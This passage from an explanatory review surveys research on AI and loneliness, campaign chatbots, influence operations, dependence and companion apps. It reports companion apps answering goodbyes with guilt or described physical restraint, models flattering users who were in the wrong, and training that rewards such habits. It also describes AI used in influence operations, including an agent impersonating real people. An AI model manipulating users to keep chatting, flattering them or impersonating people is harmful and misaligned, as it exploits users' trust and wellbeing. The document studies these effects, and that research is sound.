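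The trial can't establish that talking to the AI made people feel worse. Someone who had to write about their worries in a notebook every day for a month might also have felt worse. A third group with a notebook would have tested this. Li's trial had a similar journal group, but its members wrote one sentence a day, which leaves little room for brooding. People also knew what they had been assigned to do, and having to confide in a machine every evening may make someone wonder whether they are lonely.

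*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in the United States that randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who took the longer break became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

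AI friendship can explain little of this, since 84% of the participants said they mostly used AI for productivity. Participants said that without AI, they had asked other people for help, so a chatbot can replace human company without being charming. For example, a student who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask the person at the next desk, and the two may end up having lunch together.

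The effects were again small, and the main one was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants knew they had given up AI, and people who take a break from a technology may report feeling better because they expect to. This wouldn't easily explain why they also reported meeting more people, unless they exaggerated that too.

### Why the results differ

| Participants | What chance decided | Result for loneliness |
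|---|---|---|
| 296 students in Canada | Classmate, chatbot or journal for two weeks | Fell with a classmate; chatbot no better than a journal |
| 2,028 adults in the UK | Warmth, topic and memory of an AI for four weeks | No clear difference by warmth |
| 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial | Text or voice, and topic, for four weeks | No significant difference |
| 12,365 adults in France | Daily personal chats or usual habits for four weeks | Rose with daily chats |
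| 625 ChatGPT users | Two weeks or one day without AI | Fell with the longer break |

The trials' results conflict less than they seem to. Li's trial had about 100 people per group, so it could easily have missed a harm as small as 0.06 standard deviations. Its result for Sam is compatible with a small harm, a small benefit or no effect. The French trial could detect effects that the Canadian and MIT trials could not.

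The trials also compared AI with different things. Li compared Sam with a classmate and a short journal, the French economists compared extra AI with normal life, and Kirk and colleagues compared one AI with another. The same AI could be worse than a friend, no worse than a diary, and equally useless in its warm and cold versions. The results may depend most on what people would otherwise have done with the time. The students with Sam could still meet people on campus all day, while the French participants apparently gave up some dinners with others.

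Some of the harm might come from what people talked about. The French participants had to discuss personal matters, and in the UK trial people who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Zhao and colleagues' participants became less lonely after giving up an AI they used mostly for work, which suggests a different cause. Both could be true, since a person can brood over personal problems with an AI and also stop asking colleagues for help.

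Better models may not change these results much. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, and the UK trial also used a model far from the best available, so AI might be capable of more than either trial showed. But the least encouraging results came from the French trial, whose participants chose their own AI in early 2026, and Zhao's, whose participants used ChatGPT. A more capable assistant may replace more human contact because it leaves people with fewer questions to ask anyone else.

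Participants chatted for only five to ten minutes a day, so the trials are weak evidence about someone who talks to a companion app for three hours. The researchers also recruited students, ChatGPT users and members of the general population, and told most of them how to use the AI. People who use companion apps have chosen to, and may benefit more, as the people who had asked for an AI did in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. They may also lose more if they use the app instead of looking for companionship elsewhere.

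People with very little company are the most likely to benefit, because an AI has less human contact to replace. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and became less lonely. That drop alone doesn't show that the chatbot helped, since people often join such programs when they feel at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. Even Li's students became about 2% less lonely by writing a sentence a day. A convincing trial would randomly assign isolated older people to a chatbot, a regular call from a volunteer or neither, and then check months later whom they were still talking to.

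## Political persuasion by chatbots outside experiments

The people in these trials, like nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments, had agreed to take part in a study. A voter who gets a text from a campaign's chatbot hasn't agreed to anything and can ignore the message. The 2026 US midterm elections offer some evidence on whether AI still persuades people under those conditions.

### Chatbots that text voters

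A growing number of political campaigns have used AI chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia and describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for talking to voters, and it can then hold thousands of conversations in a day. Some of these chatbots try to change people's minds. They also record what voters care about, which a campaign may find useful even if the chatbots persuade no one.

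More details are available about a chatbot used in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, though they come from the company that sold it, Convos, and the group that paid for it, Defend Our Courts. The group supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the chatbot texted more than 1.1 million voters whom the group had identified as undecided. It introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record.

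Just over 10,000 people replied, or about 0.9%. Deseret News (2026) reports the same number of "conversations", so a conversation may mean only a single reply. Taylor won easily, but determining whether the chatbot helped would require comparing the voters it texted with similar voters who got no text.

Convos encourages campaigns to disclose in their first message that voters are texting with an AI. Its co-founder Andrew Missey says that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know this, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. The article adds that many voters are so tired of political texts that they ignore them, and that iPhones can now filter such texts out of the main inbox.

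In an opinion piece, *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Missey gives the example of a campaign that texts 100,000 people and has to handle 20,000 replies. At the Wisconsin rate, it would get about 900. Subtext, another vendor, advertises a peak reply rate of 4.77% and calls this nearly five times the industry standard, which implies that about 1% of people usually reply to political texts. The Wisconsin chatbot therefore got replies at about the same rate as an ordinary political text. This makes sense because people decide whether to reply after reading one short opening message, before they have seen how well the AI converses.

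### From 100,000 texts to a few votes

One campaign's figures make it possible to estimate how many people have the kind of conversation that experiments study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes them from the CBS report: 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the campaign texts 100,000 people, it gets

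100,000 × 0.017 = 1,700 replies,

and between 1,700 × 0.10 = 170 and 1,700 × 0.20 = 340 long conversations.

A typical chat in the contests between AI and human persuaders lasted 14 minutes, so some of the people who left before an hour may also have had a comparable conversation. But an hour of texting can consist of five messages with long gaps between them. The range of 170 to 340 is a rough guess, and 1,700 is the upper limit.

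The next step is to assume that the chatbot persuades these people as well as the pro-Harris AI did in the US election experiment, where one in 21 opponents switched. The table is also based on the assumption that changes in voting intentions fade as fast as changes in opinions did in the levers study, where 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

| Stage | People per 100,000 texted |
|---|---|
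| Reply | 1,700 |
| Stay for an hour or more | 170–340 |
| Say they will switch | 8–16 |
| Still say so a month later | 3–7 |

A campaign can avoid most of the fading by sending its texts in the last week. It could also do better if shorter chats persuade people too. If all 1,700 people who replied were opponents and had a full conversation, about 80 would switch their votes. Under the same generous assumptions, fewer than 500 of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin would have switched, which could decide only a very close race.

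The real number is probably lower, because many people who reply will already support the candidate. Missey describes them as a campaign's most engaged audience. In the election experiments, AI had its largest effects on people who knew little about politics, who may be the least likely to answer a text about a judge.

The reply rate also determines whether a chatbot is cheap, because talking to one more person costs almost nothing, but the campaign has to pay for every text, including the ones people ignore. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Suppose a text costs 3 cents (an invented price). Sending 100,000 texts then costs $3,000, and if 8 to 16 people switch, the campaign pays about $190 to $370 for each. With Missey's 20,000 replies,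 the same calculation gives $16 to $31.

### Influence operations

Governments and political groups also use AI to influence people covertly. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the influence operations they find on their own services. They often rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation has spread. A Category Two operation has posted on several platforms, but there is no evidence that real communities picked up its material. A Category Three operation shows some signs of having reached real audiences.

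Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report got beyond Category Two. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recent operations score slightly higher. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute with a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. Most of the posts ChatGPT wrote to promote the site got few views.

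Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers several more operations that used Claude.

| Operation | What the AI did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fake institute, Russia | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Low Category Three; linked Telegram channels mostly had 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Election platform, Malaysia | Helped run about 1,000 fake accounts and rewrote news | Category Two |
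| State media, Russia | Wrote and edited news items | From about 2,000 views for one post to a live broadcast |
| State propaganda bodies, Iran | Planned campaigns and wrote posts | Category Three |
| Fake news, Bangladesh | Wrote headlines and stories in bulk | Category Three |

The ratings are only a rough guide to audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. In Malaysia, part of the work was faking an audience, and someone using the platform asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The Russian state outlets already had real readers and viewers before they used Claude.

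In most of this activity, the AI wrote posts and articles for strangers to read, so it doesn't test what the experiments measured. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that the groups behind such activity typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. An operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, came closer to personal persuasion. According to Anthropic, it used an AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. Audience size would be a poor measure of its success, because a few recruits could matter more than a large number of views.

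These reports probably cover clumsy operations better than skillful ones. Companies can only describe the operations they catch, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the reports can't show how common such operations are. An operation with a few quiet accounts could also have gone undetected. But the low audience figures for the operations that were caught are fairly believable, because a company has little reason to understate the reach of an operation it is proud of stopping.

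### Do the experiments mislead?

Tadepalli thinks experiments overstate how persuasive chatbots are in the real world. Participants have signed up to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A real canvasser first has to get people to listen. Tadepalli also argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects in elections or on social media, but there is no sign of them.

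Tadepalli's discussion of social media relies mostly on personal impressions. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may well be true, but people don't always notice when AI persuades them. In the covert test on Reddit, users conceded points to AI accounts without voicing any suspicion.

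Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, shares some of these doubts and rates AI overall between an average person and an average professional, though with only moderate confidence. Linch also thinks experiments may understate what the newest models can do, because studies lag behind the models and researchers face practical and ethical limits on how hard they can push the models.

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but advises against panic. He thinks it is hard to get people's attention and harder to change a view they already hold, and he expects both obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Good uses would face the same obstacles, so a public health service with a very persuasive chatbot would still have trouble getting smokers to talk to it.

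Much of this disagreement is about whether getting attention is part of persuasion. Linch includes it, which lowers AI's rating. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only what happens once a person is already chatting with an AI or another person. By the calculation above, an AI could be as persuasive as they found and still change only a handful of votes per 100,000 texts. So we should expect a weak effect on elections even if the experiments are right.

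Whether AI is less persuasive outside experiments even when people do listen is a separate question. To answer it, a campaign would have to find out what voters thought before and after they talked to its chatbot. The figures from Wisconsin and CBS count replies and time spent, so they can't show whether anyone who stayed for an hour changed their mind.

AI's effect on votes may also be small because few campaigns have used it to talk to voters. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026) asked its members about the most valuable ways AI had helped their work. In 2026, 38% named drafting proposals and internal material, while 20% named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, down from 26% a year earlier.

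Some uses may also be secret. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data and seemed far behind on advertising, but later turned out to have relied heavily on digital ads and the data firm Cambridge Analytica. The article suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. That possibility is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that AI had an effect.

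### Why polling errors can't settle it

Tadepalli finds the election results the most compelling evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have gained from a late swing that polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

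But viewers can't ask an AI-generated ad questions, so the experiments on AI conversations provide little evidence of how well it should work. The campaign chatbots in Wisconsin and West Virginia supported a liberal judge and a Democrat, so someone could just as easily argue, with equally poor evidence, that Democrats beat their polls because of chatbots.

Polls also pick up earlier persuasion, because a voter who changes her mind in September will give her new answer to a pollster in October. Persuasion would cause a polling error only if it happened very late. Pollsters can also reach too few of one party's supporters or misjudge who will turn out, and either mistake can easily be larger than any effect of AI. In the calculation above, chatbots changed at most 16 votes per 100,000 people texted, or 0.016 percentage points, and the polling error was more than a hundred times as large.

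Such a small effect would be hard to detect even in a proper experiment if it compared everyone who got a text with everyone who didn't. By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 150 million voters in each group, or 300 million in total, which is more than the number of adults in the United States.

Studying only the people who reply would be much easier. A campaign could randomly give half of them the persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only answers questions about where and when to vote. If 10,000 people replied, as in Wisconsin, and all of them later reported their vote in a survey, the campaign could reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. That is less than the one in 21 who switched in the US experiment. The obvious reason not to do this is that the campaign would give up the chance to persuade half of the people who replied.

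### When voters start the conversation

Attention is much less of a problem when people go to a chatbot with their own questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Other surveys found less interest. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a survey from May in which 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for talking to friends, family or colleagues.

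*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that only 8% of adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The survey questions differ, and people often don't do what they plan to do, so 8% is the safest figure for actual use. That is still about 20 million people, and the percentage is nearly five times that of voters who replied to the campaign chatbot in Tadepalli's example.

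Bode and Groome also report on research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined what people ask Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the questions in his data were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for.

That makes deliberate persuasion less likely, but a factual answer can still change someone's mind. Facts persuaded people most in the experiments, and a chatbot that answers a question about a candidate's record has to choose which facts to include and can get them wrong. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote, and who can vote, were generally about 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. A candidate could lose a vote because a chatbot gave a supporter the wrong date, even if the supporter's opinion hadn't changed.

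Some voters do ask chatbots for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman who asked Claude for help stopping the Republican Spencer Pratt in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. Because the goal was her own, this was closer to advice than to persuasion. But if thousands of people in the same city ask the same question, they may all get the same recommendation. That would resemble, on a small scale, Sam Altman's worry that a single model could influence the whole world without anyone intending it.

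Bad advice can have the same effect. Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told Deseret News that he asked ChatGPT for voting advice in 2024, describing himself as a "MAGA Republican". The chatbot picked a candidate on the false grounds that Trump had endorsed them.

What chatbots tell voters can also change during a campaign. Fortune (2025) reports on a study led by Sarah Cen of 16 million AI responses about the 2024 US election, which tracked how strongly models associated candidates with various traits. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent", and Harris gained some of what he lost. The models may just have been reflecting the news. The finding doesn't show whether such changes affect voters' choices.

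The evidence on choices comes from deliberately slanted models. Deseret News cites a 2025 paper in which models with a built-in partisan bias shifted people's opinions whether or not they already leaned that way. This shows that a company could shift opinions by slanting its chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, which are presumably less slanted.

Campaigns are already trying to influence chatbots' answers. *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, an article by the news outlet NOTUS, reports on a study of how chatbots answer political questions. The study advised campaigns to explain their candidates' positions on specific issues more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and party platforms. Chatbots also frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. NOTUS looked for right-leaning organizations with tools for collecting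 chatbots' answers and advising candidates on how to change them, and found none. A voter who asks a chatbot a neutral question may therefore get an answer that only one campaign has tried to influence.

The effect on each person could still be slight. In the book-shopping experiment, a chatbot that wasn't told to persuade steered people only a little more than an ordinary search page did. A similar test for elections would randomly assign voters to ask either a chatbot or a search engine about the candidates, then compare their choices. Even a tiny effect could add up. If chatbots changed the vote of one in 1,000 of the 20 million people who used them (an invented rate), 20,000 votes would change. Those votes would be spread across the country, and the changes would partly cancel out if different chatbots leaned in different directions.

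## Usage records, surveys and case reports on dependence

If one in a thousand ChatGPT users depended on it and couldn't easily cut back, that would be more than a million people. A trial with 300 people in each group would probably include none of them, and researchers couldn't reasonably assign anyone to spend three hours a night with a companion app. Most of what we know about the heaviest users therefore comes from company records, surveys and individual cases, which are better at showing what happens than why.

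### How many conversations are emotional

In June 2025 Anthropic counted what it called affective conversations with Claude, in which people wanted things like coaching, counseling, companionship, roleplay or relationship advice. These made up 2.9% of all conversations, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that long counseling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship that people hadn't sought.

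A newer analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), started with a million conversations and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. In 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. More than half of those questions were about health or careers, and 12% were about relationships (about 0.7% of all the conversations). The newer category includes questions about medication and credit card debt, so the increase from 2.9% to 6% doesn't mean that emotional use doubled.

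Counting each user only once also hides the people most likely to be dependent, because someone who confides in Claude every night counts the same as someone who asked it one question about a mortgage. Research on ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab suggests that emotional use is concentrated among a few people. The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of affection or emotional support, and even among heavy users of its voice mode, only a small group often talked to it in an emotionally expressive way.

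Emotional and practical use are also hard to separate. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT use, at 28.1% of requests. A man who wants help wording a text to his ex-wife is asking for practical advice, but he may also want someone to talk to.

### From 0.15% to 1.8 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company looked for attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to what dependence means here.

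At the time, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer put the number of people at 1.2 million. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the percentage hasn't changed, the number is now

1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 people a week.

The percentage may well have changed, because OpenAI has since replaced its models and trained the new ones to encourage attached users to spend time with other people. It is also a weekly figure, so the total over a year is about 1.8 million if the same people show signs every week, and could be many times higher if different people do.

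OpenAI warns that its detection software also flags some people by mistake, which matters a lot when the problem is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of every million users are too attached. The software catches 800 of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else, which is another 999 people. It would report a rate of 0.18% instead of the true 0.1%, and more than half of the people it flagged would not be too attached. The software could also miss people who depend on ChatGPT but never write anything that shows it.

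### Transcripts from companion apps

People use companion apps very differently from general assistants. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* summarizes a study of companion-app chat logs in which 80% of sessions involved emotional and social support and 68% involved romantic or intimate roleplay. People who used chatbots more for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, especially those who gave companionship as their main reason for using them. The study couldn't establish whether using chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people were more likely to turn to them.

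In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They looked for signs of what they call emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens someone's own judgment, and separately for harm, such as withdrawal from friends. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm in only 10.5% (about 12).

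One sign anywhere in a conversation was enough to count toward the 63.2%, and only 9.8% of users' messages contained any. Among donors whose chats had usable dates, half had histories that covered only a few hours. A history that short can show that someone relied on a chatbot for comfort, but not whether they could stop. But transcripts may miss some of the harm, since a person who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the app. The donors may also be unusual, because only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share any of their chats.

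*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chats with a general assistant. Its researchers rated the risk that a chat would distort a person's beliefs or take over their judgment, and the risk was higher in chats with stronger signs of dependence. Among chats with at least moderate risk, signs that this had actually happened were most common when people were attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. However, the ratings of attachment and its consequences come from the same text, and people who write openly about their feelings may reveal more of both.

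### Apps that delay a goodbye

A companion app's replies can also discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four messages, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply.

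| App | Goodbyes answered with an emotional tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 27% |
| Chai | 14% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%.

The most common tactic, about a third of the total, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do without being manipulative. In other replies, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it or described physically holding the user back.

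De Freitas and colleagues point out that the five apps make money through advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer. But the replies alone aren't enough to show that the companies planned this. Several of the apps host huge numbers of characters, and a model playing a possessive boyfriend may refuse to let someone go because that is how such characters behave in fiction.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 Americans chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

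| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaining that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

People sent about 16 times as many messages when the chatbot promised to say one more thing as when it gave an ordinary goodbye (the paper's summary says 14 times). The ratio is so large partly because people who got an ordinary goodbye hardly wrote anything. Those who got the promise stayed 82 seconds longer.

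People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Hearing that Jessie had one more thing to say made them curious, and the pushier replies provoked them into answering back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One offered to come back after eight that evening, even though Jessie's last message had described grabbing them by the arm. Nass and Reeves would have expected this politeness, although their best-known experiment on politeness toward computers didn't replicate.

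The participants hadn't decided to leave, since the researchers told them when to say goodbye and asked them to wait for the reply. At home, someone who needs to get back to cooking might ignore the reply. People also don't always say goodbye. Only 11.5% of chats with Flourish contained a farewell, though the share was much higher in long conversations.

A longer chat also doesn't mean that people will come back, so a company that tracked only minutes could easily mistake irritated users for loyal ones. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and complain about it to others, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps tend to have very long sessions but lose many of their users over time.

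### Flattery and the wish to return

Sycophancy is a more pleasant way to keep people interested. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the tests used 2,000 Reddit posts by people who had asked a forum whether they were in the wrong and been told that they were. The models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

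In one of their experiments, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI. The AI took some people's side and disapproved of what others had done. Those whose side it took became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, thought its answers were better, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

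People said they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did. The researchers also compared the flattering AI only with one that disapproved of people, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The result therefore shows that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong, but not that they prefer flattery to a sympathetic reply that also explains the other person's side. The preference might also fade, since a warm AI lost most of its lead in popularity during the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

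In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that an AI had written the advice and others that a human had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its advice influenced their judgment just as much.

In Anthropic's records of ordinary use, a Claude model graded other Claude models and found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people asked for personal guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic after the user had argued with it. These rates are lower than the 51% Cheng and colleagues found, but the figures aren't comparable because Cheng and colleagues used different models and chose posts where the user was in the wrong. The Claude grader may also have missed some flattery that an outsider would notice.

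These rates can change quickly. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems designed to elicit flattery, and in tests it was sycophantic about half as often as the previous version. Other parts of its training also changed, so the company couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the invented problems.

### How training can reward flattery and clinginess

A chatbot can develop these habits without anyone intending it. During post-training, developers often show people two replies, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scores highly.

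Suppose that two replies are equally useful, except that one agrees with the user, and that people choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) In the standard mathematical model of such choices, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

The effect on the chatbot depends on how strongly the developers hold it to its earlier behavior, which they control with a setting called β. If the chatbot used to give the two replies equally often, the odds of the agreeable one after complete training are

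e^(0.20 ÷ β) to 1.

With β at 0.1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot now agrees 88% of the time. Real training usually doesn't go this far, but a slight preference among users can still become a strong tendency in the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

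Training a chatbot to maximize the time people spend with it could produce the clingy goodbyes in the same way. Replies that kept people chatting for another 82 seconds would score higher than an ordinary goodbye, so the chatbot would learn to use them, even if no one at the company intended to exploit curiosity. We don't know whether this happened at any of the five apps. Cheng and colleagues think that developers have little reason to fix such problems if users like the result. A user can rate a reply immediately but may not notice the harm until months later, for example if a friend she never apologized to stops calling.

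### Surveys of adults and teenagers

A good survey can reach people who use any chatbot or none, whereas company records cover one product at a time. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* attributes the 12% figure to the Pew Research Center.

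Four percent of American adults is about 10 million people. That can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations, because the survey counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who asks for 50 recipes and has one heart-to-heart would count fully in the survey but hardly at all in Anthropic's records. Also, many people who want a companion use an app designed for that instead of Claude.

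The number of people who prefer talking to AI is harder to establish. According to Cheng and colleagues, a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that nearly a third of US teenagers talk to AI instead of humans for "serious conversations". The newsletter selfctrl describes the figure differently, as a third of young people who use AI companions preferring to discuss something hard with a chatbot rather than a trusted adult. If the figure covers only companion users, the share of all teenagers is smaller.

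The two descriptions also measure different things. A boy who asks a chatbot about his parents' divorce at midnight has chosen it over a person, but perhaps because everyone he would rather talk to was asleep. Neither figure shows that a third of teenagers prefer AI conversation in general.

### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

In the 12-month study mentioned earlier, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed the same people up to four times because a single survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first.

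*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the 2,149 participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months. That is far more than the 4% of American adults who use one for companionship, mainly because social use here includes asking for advice on life decisions.

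People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Lonely people seem to turn to chatbots, but that may not fully explain the link between isolation and chatbot use.

Something else could still have caused both changes. The researchers checked for a few major events, including moving house, breakups and becoming a parent. People tended to feel less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are less likely to explain the pattern. The surveys left out many other possible causes.

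The evidence that chatbot use comes before loneliness depends on a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected. In Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that the broader measure reflects a stable part of how people see themselves, which a few months with a chatbot would barely affect. That is reasonable, but one of the two results could also be a fluke. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory.

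The French trial, in which randomly assigned daily chats made people slightly lonelier, makes a small but real effect more believable.

Some of the loneliness that people blame on chatbots also predates chatbots. Valeria Pfeifer of the University of Missouri-Kansas City combined 22 studies in which people wore small audio recorders. She estimates that people spoke 338 fewer words per day each year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28%.

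Some uses of AI may even encourage people to talk to each other. In another experiment that Dunn worked on, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them practiced it with an AI. Those who practiced were more likely than the others to have the conversation.

### Personal accounts and reports of delusions

Surveys capture little of what it is like to become attached to a chatbot. In January 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong described the experience in a post called *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*. The writer knew how language models worked and had been rather scornful of them, but fell in love with a Character.AI character within days and began to worry about whether keeping the character confined was ethical.

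The post shows that understanding the technology doesn't always protect people. It can't show how often this happens, because people who tried the same app and got bored had no reason to write about it. The writer also looked back on the episode critically soon afterwards, so it is an example of sudden attachment more than lasting dependence.

Stronger evidence of attachment comes from cases where a company removed or changed a companion. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described it as losing a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Replika users reacted similarly when the company removed erotic roleplay. In both cases, the company decided on the change, so users were probably not already grieving for some other reason. But grief isn't the same as dependence, and users who didn't mind had less reason to speak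 up.

The most serious reports involve delusions. Some people have ended up in hospital, divorced or dead after long, intense conversations with ChatGPT, according to a news report quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs*. Some of their relatives allege that the chatbot fueled their paranoia. The term sometimes used for this, "AI psychosis", implies that AI is the cause, which these reports can't establish.

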